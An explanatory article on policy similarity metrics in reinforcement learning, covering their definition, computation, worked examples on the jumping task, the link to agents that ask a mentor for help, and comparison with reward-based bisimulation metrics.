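# Policy similarity metrics: judging how familiar a state is by the actions it calls for

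## What does it mean for a state to be behaviourally familiar?

In reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns from rewards, a policy similarity metric (PSM) is a distance between situations the agent can meet. Two situations are close when the best actions in them, now and in the steps that follow, are the same, no matter how different they look or what rewards they bring. Agarwal, Machado and colleagues introduced the metric in *Contrastive Behavioral Similarity Embeddings for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) to help agents trained in a few environments cope with new ones.

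### Agents, rewards and policies

At each step, the agent is in some state *x* and picks an action *a*. It then receives a numerical reward *R*(*x*, *a*) and moves to a next state. The next state may depend partly on chance, so an environment also has transition probabilities *P*(*x*′ | *x*, *a*), which give the probability of reaching *x*′ after taking *a* in *x*.

The agent's goal is a large total reward over time, with later rewards counting for less. The discount factor γ, a number from 0 up to but not including 1, fixes how much less. The discounted total from step *t* onwards, or return, is

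$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

With γ = 0.99, a reward a hundred steps away counts for about 37% as much as the same reward now. With γ = 0.9, it counts for less than 0.003% as much, which is small enough for the agent to ignore.

A policy π is a rule for choosing actions, and π(*a* | *x*) is the probability that it picks *a* in state *x*. The optimal policy, π\*, has the highest expected return. The action value *Q*\*(*x*, *a*) is the expected return from taking action *a* in state *x* and acting optimally afterwards, so the optimal policy always picks an action with the highest value. Action values contain information that the policy doesn't. For example, two states can share a best action even though the second-best action is almost as good in one state and disastrous in the other, and a list of best actions doesn't show that difference.

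### Acting or asking

Most learning algorithms find good actions by trying bad ones as well. In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) object that this makes sense only if every mistake is recoverable. A surgical robot, for example, should not try all possible behaviours. But an agent that can learn only by trying actions cannot know beforehand whether an untried one would lead to paradise or disaster. Plaut et al. therefore let the agent ask a mentor for help, such as a doctor who oversees an AI doctor or a human driver who can take over a robotic vehicle.

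An agent defers when it lets a mentor choose its action. In Cohen and Hutter (2020), *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, the agent is more likely to defer when there is a greater possibility that the mentor could earn much more reward.

An agent with a mentor has to decide when to ask for help, since always asking saves nobody any work and never asking makes the mentor useless. Cohen and Hutter's agent decides by maintaining probabilities over models of the mentor and updating them as evidence comes in. Plaut, Zhu and Russell point out that such calculations become intractable in complex environments, and they use a simpler measure, the distance between the present situation and earlier ones.

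*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim et al., 2025) turns this into a procedure, in which a state is familiar if it is near one where the mentor took the action the agent is about to take. Whenever the agent asks for help because a state is unfamiliar, it stores that state with the mentor's action. In a new state, an ordinary learning algorithm proposes an action, and the agent finds the nearest stored state in which the mentor chose that action. If the distance is below a threshold, the agent takes the proposed action; otherwise, it asks for help.

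The procedure rests on an assumption that they call local generalization:

$$|\mu(x, \pi^m(x)) - \mu(x, \pi^m(y))| \le L\,\|x - y\|$$

Here μ(*x*, *a*) is the chance of avoiding catastrophe when the agent takes action *a* in state *x*, π^m is the mentor's policy and *L* is a constant. The left side is the change in safety when the agent, in state *x*, takes the action that the mentor would take in *y*. The right side is the distance between the two states, times *L*. The mentor's advice for a nearby state is therefore nearly as safe as its advice for the current one. Given this and some standard conditions, they prove that the agent's average shortfall against the mentor and its rate of asking for help both go to zero over time.

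The proof doesn't specify which distance to use, and a lot depends on that choice. Plaut and colleagues give the example of two X-rays, one with a 3 mm spot and one with a 3.1 mm spot. Normally the two carry a similar risk of cancer. But if the risk jumped for any spot above 3 mm, an encoding that recorded only size would place the two cases close together when they should be far apart. Plaut and colleagues reply that a more nuanced encoding would recognise the two as dissimilar. That's true, but most of the difficulty then lies in finding such an encoding. They also list as a limitation that the algorithm needs perfectly computed distances. They liken this to having a perfect detector of out-of-distribution inputs (inputs unlike those seen before), which nobody has.

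Experiments suggest that deciding whether to ask for help is hard in practice too. In *Learning to Coordinate with Experts*, Danesh, Trinh and colleagues (2025) set up a benchmark in which a novice agent, competent on its training tasks, faces changed ones. At every step, it must either act or hand control to an expert, which incurs a penalty. They compared 23 methods in 19 environments. No method was consistently best, and all performed substantially worse than the best achievable policy for dividing the work.

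Agents built on large language models have a related problem, because they sometimes fail to ask for information they need and sometimes ask about the wrong things. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) removed or muddled several pieces of necessary information in each of a set of programming and database tasks, and gave the agent a tool for questioning a simulated human. In the April 2026 results, Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded on 90.7% of the database tasks with full information and 39.3% when it had to notice the gaps and ask. GPT-5.3-Codex fell from 86.0% to 5.3%, having asked about only 14% of the gaps. Gemini 3.1 Pro asked about 59% of them, but barely a third of its questions were relevant. These agents lacked facts, which isn't quite the same as being in an unfamiliar state, so a better measure of distance between states would not necessarily have helped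 them.

### What "familiar" could mean

Suppose a taxi driver clearly remembers waiting at a red light on a sunny high street, with a passenger paying £10 and a straight road to the station once the light changes.

In a second case, the street, the sunshine and the passenger are the same, but the light is green. A camera would record almost the same picture, and the fare is unchanged. But the driver should now go, and one who relied on the resemblance would stay stopped. In a third case, the driver is at a red light in a strange town, on a rainy night, with a straight road ahead and a passenger paying £60. Hardly anything in the picture matches and the fare is six times as high, but the driver should do what worked before: stop, wait, then go straight on.

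We can judge a state's familiarity in at least three ways, by how it looks, the rewards it offers and the actions it calls for, and these can disagree. Echchahed and Castro (2025), in *A Survey of State Representation Learning for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of driving, where the traffic lights matter but the colour of the buildings may be irrelevant, however visible it is. Rewards seem a better guide than appearance because the agent is trying to obtain them, and an older family of distances, the bisimulation metrics, compares states by their rewards and by where they lead. Agarwal and colleagues object that comparing rewards can separate states that call for the same behaviour and group states that call for different behaviour.

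A new state is behaviourally familiar to the extent that it calls for actions similar to those called for in training states. Later actions have to count as well as the first. Otherwise, a red light before a left turn would be the same situation as a red light before driving straight on, because the driver stops at both.

Behavioural familiarity is an attractive notion for an agent that borrows a mentor's advice. If the mentor acts optimally and two states call for the same action, the borrowed action is the right one, so the left side of the local-generalization inequality is zero. Similarity in appearance doesn't guarantee this, because states that look alike can call for different actions.

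Comparing the actions called for in a new state with those called for in a training state requires knowing the right action in the new state, and an agent that knew it would not need to ask how familiar the state is. Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge that computing the exact distance to a new environment requires that environment's optimal policy. They instead compute distances among the training environments, where an optimal policy or a decent approximation is available, and train a neural network to reflect those distances using only what the agent observes. Experiments are needed to check whether the network places a new state correctly. Judging familiarity by appearance is cruder, but it doesn't require knowing the right action in advance.

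### The jumping task

A small video game is a clearer example than the taxi. Tachet des Combes, Bachman and van Seijen (2018) designed it in *Learning Invariances for Policy Generalization*, and Agarwal and colleagues used it as their main case study.

The agent is a rectangle that starts on the ground at the left of the screen, with an obstacle somewhere to its right. It observes only the pixels and has two actions. *Right* moves it one pixel to the right. *Jump* sends it up along a slanted line and down again on the far side, and its actions have no effect while it is in the air. It earns a reward of 1 for every pixel it moves to the right, including in the air. The episode ends when the agent reaches the right edge or touches the obstacle. The designers chose the sizes so that only one take-off distance works, and the agent hits the obstacle if it jumps even a pixel too early or too late.

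The obstacle's position and the floor's height vary from task to task. The 2018 version had 1,271 combinations. Agarwal and colleagues use 26 obstacle positions and 11 floor heights, which gives 286 tasks. They treat each task as an environment with its own set of states. No screen in a new task appears in an old one, so an agent can't choose its actions by looking up what it did last time.

On one screen, the floor is low, the obstacle is near the left, and the agent stands three pixels short of the take-off point. On another, the floor is high and the obstacle is far to the right, but the agent is again three pixels short. Both states call for *right, right, right, jump*. Their future rewards differ because the first agent has further to travel before it reaches the edge of the screen, and the images differ even more. In the original game, the screen is 60 by 60 pixels, and raising the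 floor by one row changes more than a hundred of them.

By contrast, suppose two screens from the same task show the agent at the take-off point and one pixel short of it. At most 20 of the 3,600 pixels differ, but the first screen calls for *jump* and the second for *right*, and confusing them ends in a crash. Measuring familiarity by counting differing pixels would get both this comparison and the previous one backwards.

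When the agent should jump depends on its distance from the obstacle. Tachet des Combes and colleagues note that an agent can extract the exact coordinates of both and still fail to generalise. It might subtract one horizontal position from the other and learn which difference should trigger a jump, which works anywhere. Or it might use the obstacle's position to recognise the task and memorise where on the screen to jump in that task. Both strategies solve every training task, so success in training doesn't show which one the agent has learned.

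### Pseudometrics and embeddings

Two mathematical notions make this precise enough to compute with. A pseudometric *d* assigns to every pair of states a number that is zero or more, such that

$$d(x,x) = 0, \qquad d(x,y) = d(y,x), \qquad d(x,z) \le d(x,y) + d(y,z).$$

A metric in the strict sense also requires that only identical states be at distance zero, a requirement that a pseudometric drops. Despite its name, the PSM is a pseudometric, because it is meant to put some different states, such as the two screens with the agent three pixels short of take-off, at distance zero.

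An embedding is a function that turns each state into a list of *k* numbers, or a point in *k*-dimensional space. In later formulas, *z*_θ(*x*) is the embedding of state *x*, where θ stands for the adjustable weights of the neural network that computes it. A good embedding for the jumping task would put those two screens at nearly the same point and keep the one-pixel pair apart. More generally, Echchahed and Castro want nearby points to represent states that are highly similar in whatever matters for the task, with the similarity fading as the distance grows.

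Measuring distance in fewer dimensions also lowers the limit on how often the agent may need to ask for help. Plaut and colleagues prove a bound on these requests that grows with the number of steps *T* as *T* to the power (2*n*+1)/(2*n*+2), where *n* is the dimension of the space in which the agent measures distance. Over a million steps, leaving other factors aside, this gives about 100,000 requests in a two-dimensional space. If each of the 3,600 pixels were a dimension, it would give about 998,000, so the agent could ask at almost every step without exceeding the bound. Real agents may do far better than this worst-case guarantee, but it helps explain why raw images are a poor place to look for neighbours.

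The PSM raises two questions. The first is whether a network that learns to judge familiarity by actions in a handful of environments can do the same for states from other environments, where it isn't given the right actions. The second is what the distance leaves out even when the network computes it exactly. A red light at an empty crossroads and a red light at a railway crossing with a train coming call for the same braking, so the distance between them can be zero, even though running the second light is a far worse mistake.

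## How is the distance between two states' future actions defined and computed?

Picture two agents that both act optimally, one starting in state *x* and the other in state *y*. Add up the steps at which they choose different actions, counting later disagreements for less. The policy similarity metric is this total, generalised to policies and environments that involve chance. Agarwal and colleagues define it by

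$$d^*(x,y) = \mathrm{DIST}\big(\pi^*(x), \pi^*(y)\big) + \gamma\, W_1(d^*)\big(P^{\pi^*}(\cdot \mid x),\, P^{\pi^*}(\cdot \mid y)\big)$$

The first term is the difference between the optimal actions in *x* and *y*. The second, discounted by γ, is the difference from the next step onwards. If *x* and *y* belong to different environments, π\* and *P* are the optimal policy and transition probabilities of each state's own environment.

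### The two terms

In the first term, π\*(*x*) is the whole list of probabilities that the optimal policy gives to the actions in *x*. When the agent chooses from a fixed menu, such as *right* and *jump*, Agarwal and colleagues use the total variation distance for DIST:

$$\mathrm{TV}(p,q) = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_a |p(a) - q(a)|$$

If one policy picks *right* with probability 0.9 and the other with probability 0.6, the distance is 0.3. If each policy always picks a single action, the distance is 0 when the two actions match and 1 when they don't. Similar actions count as no closer than dissimilar ones, so if the actions were steering angles, 5° left would be as far from 6° left as from a hard right.

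For continuous actions, such as the forces that a robot's motors apply, the distance used is the sum of the absolute differences between the two policies' mean actions (the ℓ1 distance). A policy that averages 0.2 on steering and 0.5 on throttle is 0.5 away from one that averages 0.1 and 0.9. Policies whose mean actions differ only slightly are therefore a small distance apart. But the distance is zero between a policy whose actions hardly vary and one whose actions vary widely around the same mean, and changing the units of one control changes the distances.

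In the second term, *P*^π\*(· | *x*) gives the probability of each next state when the agent takes the optimal action in *x*. The Wasserstein distance *W*₁(*d*) compares two such distributions. It is the least cost of moving the probability mass of one onto the other, when moving a unit of mass from *x*′ to *y*′ costs *d*(*x*′, *y*′):

$$W_1(d)(P,Q) = \min_{\Gamma} \sum_{x',y'} \Gamma(x',y')\, d(x',y')$$

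Each Γ is a transport plan, a table of non-negative amounts whose rows add up to *P* and whose columns add up to *Q*.

Suppose one driver waits at a red light that will be green at the next step with probability 0.7, and another waits at one that will be green with probability 0.5. Let the distance between two lights be 0 if they are the same color and 1 if they are different colors. The matching with the smallest average distance pairs green with green for 0.5 of the probability and red with red for 0.3. The remaining 0.2 pairs green with red, so the Wasserstein distance is 0.2. If both probabilities were 0.5, the distance would be 0, even though the two lights might change at different moments.

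### Why there is exactly one solution

The distance *d*\* appears on both sides of its own definition, so it isn't obvious that any distance satisfies the equation, or that only one does. Agarwal and colleagues settle this by treating the right-hand side as an update *F*, which takes any candidate distance *d* and returns a new one:

$$F(d)(x,y) = \mathrm{DIST}\big(\pi^*(x), \pi^*(y)\big) + \gamma\, W_1(d)\big(P^{\pi^*}(\cdot \mid x),\, P^{\pi^*}(\cdot \mid y)\big)$$

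If we start with a distance of zero between every pair of states, the first update gives the difference between present actions. The second update adds the difference between the next step's actions, and so on. A solution is a distance that the update leaves unchanged.

Now take two candidates, *d* and *d*′, and let ‖*d* − *d*′‖ be the largest gap between them over all pairs of states. When we update both, the DIST terms are the same and cancel. For the Wasserstein terms, take the cheapest transport plan under *d*′ and price it under *d* instead. Each unit of mass costs at most ‖*d* − *d*′‖ more, and the total mass is 1, so the whole plan costs at most that much more. The cheapest plan under *d* can only be cheaper still. Multiplying by γ gives

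$$\|F(d) - F(d')\| \le \gamma\, \|d - d'\|$$

A contraction is an update that multiplies the gap between any two candidate solutions by at most a fixed factor below 1. It can't have two different solutions, because the update would have to leave both unchanged while bringing them closer together. Banach's fixed-point theorem guarantees that a solution exists and that repeated updates approach it from any starting point.

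The argument holds only if DIST has an upper limit, because otherwise the gaps could be infinite. Total variation never exceeds 1, so the PSM never exceeds 1 + γ + γ² + …, which equals 1/(1 − γ). The ℓ1 distance has an upper limit only if the actions are bounded, as when a motor has a maximum force.

We can use the same reasoning to estimate how long the computation takes. If the computation starts from zero and uses total variation, the error after *n* updates is at most γⁿ/(1 − γ). This bound falls below 0.01 after 66 updates when γ is 0.9 and after 917 when γ is 0.99.

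### Environments without chance

In a deterministic environment, each action leads to exactly one next state, so all the probability mass sits in one place on each side and there is only one way to move it. Castro (2019), in *Scalable methods for computing state similarity in deterministic Markov Decision Processes*, proved that the Wasserstein distance then reduces to the distance between the two next states. Agarwal and colleagues use the same observation to simplify their recursion to

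$$d^*(x,y) = \mathrm{DIST}\big(\pi^*(x), \pi^*(y)\big) + \gamma\, d^*(x', y')$$

where *x*′ and *y*′ are the states that follow *x* and *y* under the optimal policies. In their presentation slides, Agarwal and colleagues unroll this one step at a time. Carried on indefinitely, the unrolling gives

$$d^*(x_0,y_0) = \sum_{t \ge 0} \gamma^t\, \mathrm{DIST}\big(\pi^*(x_t), \pi^*(y_t)\big)$$

which is the running total of disagreements from the start of this section. It compares the two futures in lockstep, the first action with the first and the second with the second.

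The computation uses one optimal trajectory from each environment. The states of one trajectory label the rows of a table, and the states of the other label the columns. Each cell's final value is the DIST between its two states plus γ times the final value of the cell diagonally below and to the right, which belongs to the pair of next states. This is dynamic programming, which solves a problem by reusing the answers to smaller ones.

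The code that Agarwal and colleagues published starts with a table of zeros and updates the whole table repeatedly until the total change falls below 0.0000001. If one trajectory finishes first, the code keeps it at its last state while the other continues, which the equation doesn't specify. This takes little computation. In their jumping experiments, a trajectory has 57 states, so a pair of tasks needs a table of 3,249 cells, and the 153 possible pairs among the 18 training tasks need just under half a million cells in total.

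### The jumping task by hand

The jumping task is simple enough to solve by hand. The formula and numbers below are worked out from the recursion and are not results from Agarwal and colleagues. They assume that episodes never end, so each agent keeps choosing *right* forever after its jump.

From a state *i* steps before its jump, the optimal future is *right* *i* times, then *jump*, then *right* for good. Compare this with a state in another task that is *j* steps before its jump. If *i* = *j*, the two agents choose the same action at every step, and the distance is 0 whatever the floor height and the obstacle's position. Otherwise they disagree exactly twice, once when the first agent jumps and once when the second does. Each disagreement has a DIST of 1, so

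$$d^* = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } i = j \\ \gamma^i + \gamma^j & \text{if } i \ne j \end{cases}$$

With γ = 0.9, *i* = 3 and *j* = 5, this is 0.729 + 0.590 = 1.32.

Dynamic programming gets the same answer by working backwards. Once both agents have jumped, the distance is 0. Just before that, the second agent jumps and the first, already past its obstacle, doesn't, so the distance is 1. One step earlier, both choose *right*, and the distance is 0.9 × 1 = 0.9. A step before that, the first agent jumps and the second doesn't, which gives 1 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 1.81. The agents agree in the three remaining steps back to the starting pair, so each step multiplies the distance by 0.9, giving 1.63, then 1.47, then 1.32.

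| Steps before the jump | Distance, γ = 0.9 | Distance, γ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 and 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 and 1 | 1.90 | 1.99 |
| 0 and 10 | 1.35 | 1.90 |
| 3 and 5 | 1.32 | 1.92 |
| 10 and 20 | 0.47 | 1.72 |

Pixel-counting does worst on the pair in which one agent is at the take-off point and the other is a single step short of it. This distance puts that pair as far apart as any in the game, which is what a jumping agent needs. But it doesn't measure how many steps apart two agents are. A state at the take-off point is closer to one ten steps short than to one a single step short. The agents disagree twice in both cases, but with the ten-step gap one of the disagreements comes later and so adds less to the distance. A distance of zero therefore has a clear meaning here, but a ranking of the non-zero distances needs careful interpretation.

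The distance also depends on the discount factor γ. At 0.9, the states 10 and 20 steps before the jump are fairly close, since both call for ten more steps to the right before their actions differ. At 0.99, which Agarwal and colleagues use when they plot these distances, nearly every mismatched pair is almost 2 apart. With γ = 0, only the present action would count. The metric's discount factor can differ from the one in the agent's task.

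### What the definition takes for granted

Agarwal and colleagues assume that each environment has a unique optimal policy, and say that this loses no generality. A rule for breaking ties can always pick out one policy, but the distance then depends on the rule. In the jumping task, the agent's actions have no effect while it is in the air, so every action there is optimal. Agarwal and colleagues use *right* for those steps. Suppose instead that one task's policy chose *right* in the air and another's chose *jump*, and that a jump lasted ten steps. With γ = 0.9, two states three steps before take-off would then be 4.27 apart instead of 0, more than twice the largest distance in the table, because of choices that have no effect. Imposing a consistent rule for breaking ties prevents this.

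All the environments must also share a set of actions, and in practice each action label must serve the same purpose in all of them. In a mirror-image jumping game, where the agent runs to the left, every running step would count as a disagreement with the original. Castro points out that actions with the same label can lead to very different behaviour from different states. His metric compares the rewards and next states that a policy produces, so it doesn't need to match labels. The PSM does need to match them, because it compares the actions themselves.

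Agarwal and colleagues set the difference between two terminal states to zero, whether the episodes ended well or badly. The recursion needs a stopping point, and this choice is harmless for comparing actions.

The most demanding assumption is access to the optimal policies of both environments.

### When the optimal policy is unknown

Outside small games, nobody usually has an optimal policy to hand, which looks like a serious objection to a distance built from one. Agarwal and colleagues reply that an approximate policy will do, and their Proposition C.3 limits the resulting error. To state it, they extend the metric so that each state comes with a policy of its own. In the extended version, *d*((*x*, π₁), (*y*, π₂)) adds up the discounted disagreements between an agent that follows π₁ from *x* and one that follows π₂ from *y*. If $\hat\pi$ is the approximate policy and $\hat d$ is the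 distance computed from it, then

$$|d^*(x,y) - \hat d(x,y)| \;\le\; d\big((x,\pi^*),(x,\hat\pi)\big) + d\big((y,\hat\pi),(y,\pi^*)\big)$$

The first term on the right is the total difference over time between the actions of two agents that start in the same state *x*, one following the optimal policy and the other the approximate one. The second term is the same sum starting from *y*. The proof uses the triangle inequality. The distance from (*x*, π\*) to (*y*, π\*) can't be greater than the length of the path through (*x*, $\hat\pi$) and (*y*, $\hat\pi$), and the middle leg of that path is $\hat d$(*x*, *y*). Swapping the two policies gives the bound in the other direction.

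The error in the computed distance can equal the bound. For example, if two states are both three steps before the jump, their true distance is 0. If the approximate policy is right in one task but jumps a step early in the other, the computed distance is 0.81 + 0.729 ≈ 1.54, with γ = 0.9 and still ignoring the ends of episodes. The approximate policy also differs from the optimal one by 1.54 in the task with the early jump, and by 0 in the other.

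The bound is much weaker for policies with small errors everywhere. Suppose the approximate policy takes the wrong action with probability 0.1 at every step. It then differs from the optimal policy by at least 0.1 per step, which adds up to at least 1 from each state when γ is 0.9. The bound therefore allows an error of 2 or more, although no two states in the jumping task are more than 1.9 apart. The actual error can be far smaller, because the bound adds up errors that would cancel. Two policies that err at the same rate have identical action probabilities wherever they call for the same action. When Agarwal and colleagues deliberately worsened their policies, the embeddings tolerated much more error than the proposition guarantees.

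The proposition also measures departures by the actions chosen, not by the reward lost. Where two actions are almost equally good, a trained policy can earn nearly the best possible return while always choosing the slightly worse one. The distances computed from that policy could then be badly wrong, so a high return in training is weaker evidence of accurate distances than it seems.

None of this helps with a new environment, for which the agent has no decent policy at all.

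### When outcomes depend on chance

Agarwal and colleagues used only environments in which they could compute the metric by dynamic programming, and they left approximating it when transitions are random to future research. Castro, Kastner and colleagues (2021), in *MICo*, say that the method needs deterministic transitions to learn the metric correctly. With random transitions, the recursion is still valid and has exactly one solution, but the Wasserstein term is hard to compute.

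One obstacle is that every update has to solve a separate transport problem for every pair of states. Castro and colleagues estimate that, in practice, one such problem takes roughly n³ operations for n states, so each update takes roughly n⁵. With 1,000 states, that is on the order of 10¹⁵ operations, though far fewer if each state can lead to only a handful of others. Ferns, Castro and colleagues (2012), in *Methods for Computing State Similarity in Markov Decision Processes*, had already tried to speed up the computation of reward-based distances with faster transport algorithms and with sampling. The resulting methods made different trade-offs between time, memory and quality.

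Estimating the distance from samples can overstate it. An agent that doesn't know the transition probabilities sees only one outcome at a time. In the example of the two drivers, if both lights turn green with probability 0.5, the Wasserstein distance between the drivers' next states is 0 because the two situations are exactly alike. But if we sample one next state for each driver, half the time one light is green and the other red, so the average distance between samples is 0.5. Collecting more of these pairs doesn't remove the error.

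*MICo* (matching under independent couplings) has this consequence too, but it is faster to compute. It replaces the optimal transport plan with one that pairs the two sets of outcomes independently, as the sampled drivers were paired. An agent can learn this distance from samples, and the computation per update grows only as the fourth power of the number of states. *Understanding Behavioral Metric Learning* (2025) still presents it as a way to avoid the computationally demanding Wasserstein distance. Castro and colleagues built it for rewards, but the same substitution would work in the PSM's recursion. It would have a serious drawback as a measure of familiarity, since a state with uncertain consequences could be at a positive distance from itself. An agent that returned to a state it had already stored might then judge it unfamiliar.

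Calo, Jonsson and colleagues (2024), in *Bisimulation Metrics are Optimal Transport Distances, and Can be Computed Efficiently*, kept the optimal transport plan and looked for a faster way to find it. They studied recursions of this form with any function as the present-step term, and using DIST there gives the PSM. The PSM is then the smallest expected discounted disagreement achievable by running the two random futures side by side and choosing at each step, without looking ahead, how to pair their chance outcomes.

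Their algorithm, Sinkhorn Value Iteration, improves the pairings a little at a time while it updates the long-term costs, rather than solving every transport problem in full. In a small grid world of four connected rooms, its estimates approached the true distance at almost the same rate no matter how roughly it carried out the intermediate steps, although the formal guarantee covers only exact steps. They also compared a nine-state grid with the four-room world, so the two environments can have different numbers of states.

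All of this assumes that the transition probabilities are known. Calo and colleagues say that learning the distances from experience, without those probabilities, needs new tools. A driving or medical agent would have to learn this way, because no one can give it the exact probabilities of what traffic or a patient will do next.

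## How does it differ from a distance based on rewards?

The PSM takes its recursion from bisimulation metrics but compares actions instead of rewards. Agarwal and colleagues made this change to carry a policy from one environment to another. Under a reward-based distance, the nearest state can be the wrong one to copy from, but reward-based distances have a guarantee that the PSM lacks.

### Two distances built from rewards

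The bisimulation metric is the solution of

$$d_\sim(x,y) = \max_a \Big( |R(x,a) - R(y,a)| + \gamma\, W_1(d_\sim)\big(P(\cdot \mid x,a),\, P(\cdot \mid y,a)\big) \Big)$$

For each action, a reward-based distance adds the difference in immediate reward between the two states to the discounted distance between the next states. The largest of these totals is the distance between the two states. They are therefore close only if every action has similar results in both, including actions that no sensible agent would take.

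Agarwal and colleagues call this distance expensive to compute and impractical for large state spaces. Castro's π-bisimulation metric is easier to approximate because it follows a single policy:

$$d_\pi(x,y) = |R^\pi(x) - R^\pi(y)| + \gamma\, W_1(d_\pi)\big(P^\pi(\cdot \mid x),\, P^\pi(\cdot \mid y)\big)$$

Here *R*^π(*x*) is the average reward when π chooses the action in *x*. If π is the optimal policy, the result is the π\*-bisimulation metric. Its formula is the same as the PSM's, except that a difference in rewards replaces DIST. The distance therefore depends only on the rewards that the optimal agents in *x* and *y* receive, even though their actions may be quite different.

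### What a small reward distance guarantees

The case for bisimulation metrics is that they limit how much two states can differ in value. For the full metric, the limit covers every action:

$$|Q^*(x,a) - Q^*(y,a)| \le d_\sim(x,y)$$

An action value is an immediate reward plus the discounted value of what follows, and the metric has a matching term for each part. The immediate rewards differ by no more than the reward term. For the discounted part, suppose that the values of any two next states differ by no more than the distance between them. A transport plan pairs up the possible next states, so their average values differ by no more than the average distance between paired states. *W*₁ is the smallest such average over all plans, so it also bounds the difference. The assumption holds when all values and distances start at zero, and each update preserves it, so it also holds for the final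 values and distances.

This is useful to an agent that borrows actions from similar states. Suppose *x* and *y* are ε apart, and the agent in *y* takes the action that is best in *x*. That action may be worth up to ε less in *y* than in *x*, and the best action in *y* may be worth up to ε more there than in *x*. The borrowed action is therefore worth within 2ε of the best action in *y*. If the agent always borrows from a state within ε, it loses at most 2ε/(1 − γ) in total.

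The PSM has no such guarantee, which would be useful to a cautious agent because it is in units of reward. The π\*-bisimulation metric keeps only the part that limits the difference between the returns from acting optimally in *x* and in *y*. It ignores actions that the optimal policies don't take, so it can't be used to tell how much return an agent would lose by using one state's optimal action in the other.

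### Two environments with the same solution

Agarwal and colleagues use two small environments to show where reward-based distances go wrong. In the first, the agent goes from *x*₀ to *x*₁ to a terminal state *x*₂. The right action is *a*₀ in *x*₀ and *a*₁ in *x*₁, and each earns a reward of *r*ₓ. The second has states *y*₀, *y*₁ and *y*₂ and the same right actions, but each earns *r*ᵧ. All other rewards are zero. Their formulas for the distances follow if a wrong action ends the episode.

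Let *r*ₓ = 1, *r*ᵧ = 3 and γ = 0.9. The start states *x*₀ and *y*₀ call for the same actions at every step. But their rewards differ by 2 at the first step and by 2 at the second, so both reward-based distances between them are 2 + 0.9 × 2 = 3.8.

The next pair of states, *x*₀ and *y*₁, call for different actions. Under π\*-bisimulation, the immediate rewards again differ by 2. At the next step, the first agent earns 1 and the second has finished, so the distance is 2 + 0.9 × 1 = 2.9. Under full bisimulation, *a*₀ gives 1 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.9 and *a*₁ gives 3, so the distance is 3, the larger of the two.

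| Pair | Same right action? | Bisimulation | π\*-bisimulation | PSM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *x*₀ and *y*₀ | yes | 3.8 | 3.8 | 0 |
| *x*₀ and *y*₁ | no | 3.0 | 2.9 | 1 to 1.9 |

The PSM's last entry is a range because the total depends on how we compare *x*₁ with a state where the episode has ended. The total is at least 1 because the present actions differ.

Suppose an agent has solved the second environment and arrives in the first. In *x*₀, it looks for the nearest known state and copies that state's action. Both reward-based distances place *x*₀ closer to *y*₁ than to *y*₀, so the agent takes *a*₁ and earns nothing, when it could have earned 1.9. (The terminal state *y*₂ is closer still, at a distance of 1.9, but it has no action to copy.) With the PSM, the agent picks *y*₀ and acts correctly.

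Full bisimulation makes this mistake whenever *r*ᵧ is more than (1 + 1/γ) times *r*ₓ, or about 2.1 times when γ is 0.9. π\*-bisimulation makes it whenever *r*ᵧ is more than double *r*ₓ. An agent that moves in the opposite direction, from the poorer environment to the richer one, correctly matches *y*₀ with *x*₀ under all three distances.

Both reward-based distances are right about value. Acting optimally earns 5.7 from *y*₀ and 1.9 from *x*₀, a difference of exactly 3.8. But the agent needed to know which action to copy, and the size of the payoff doesn't determine that.

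### Too strict and too lax

In the example, reward-based distances are too strict because they separate states that have the same solution. Agarwal and colleagues prove that two environments can exist in which every pair of states at PSM distance zero is separated under π\*-bisimulation by almost the largest distance the rewards allow, |*R*max − *R*min|/(1 − γ). This can happen when the same behaviour earns close to the maximum reward at every step in one environment and close to the minimum in the other. With rewards between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.9, the distance is then nearly 10, although an agent could copy its actions from one environment to the other without error.

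π\*-bisimulation can also be too lax, and the jumping task is a good place to see this. The reward there is 1 per pixel, so an optimal agent that moves one pixel per step throughout earns 1 at every step until it reaches the edge. Its future rewards then depend only on how far away the edge is, and the obstacle makes no difference to them.

Suppose the obstacles in two tasks are ten pixels apart and both agents are in the same column of the screen, one at its take-off point and the other ten steps short. They should take different actions, but their future rewards are identical, so their π\*-bisimulation distance is 0, whereas their PSM distance is 1.35 when γ is 0.9. If each agent is instead three steps before its own jump, with 30 pixels left to the edge in one task and 40 in the other, both should do the same thing, but their π\*-bisimulation distance is about 0.28. An agent that used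 π\*-bisimulation to find its nearest neighbour would match states by column and jump in the wrong place.

Full bisimulation avoids the laxness here because it also compares what happens when both agents go right, which makes the agent at the take-off point crash. If the full distance between two states is zero, each action has the same value in both, so the best actions are the same. But full bisimulation is also even stricter, since it puts two states with the same best action far apart if a mistake loses much more reward in one than in the other. This is unhelpful for copying actions, but it could be what a driver needs to decide how careful to be. Full bisimulation would separate the red light at the empty crossroads from the one at the railway crossing, provided the rewards reflect the danger.

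### A guarantee about copied actions

The PSM's own guarantee is about actions. Suppose an agent has solved environment 𝒳 and enters environment 𝒴. In each new state *y*, it finds the nearest known state under the PSM, written *x̃*ᵧ, and copies the optimal action from there. Call the resulting policy π̃. Theorem 1 of Agarwal and colleagues limits how often this goes wrong:

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t \ge 0} \gamma^t\, \mathrm{TV}\big(\tilde\pi(Y_t), \pi^*(Y_t)\big)\Big] \;\le\; \frac{1+\gamma}{1-\gamma}\; d^*(\tilde x_y, y)$$

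*Y*₀ is the starting state *y*, and *Y*₁, *Y*₂ and so on are the states the agent reaches by following the copied actions. The left side is the expected discounted disagreement between those actions and the optimal ones. The right side depends only on the distance from the starting state to its match. If that distance is zero, the copied policy is optimal.

The proof works through the future one step at a time. The disagreement at the first step is the DIST term of *d*\*. For later steps, we suppose that the agent had taken the right action. The transport plan in *d*\* pairs each possible next state with some known state, and the nearest known state can't be further away than that partner. The average distance from the next state to its nearest known state is therefore no more than the Wasserstein term, and we can apply the theorem again from the next state.

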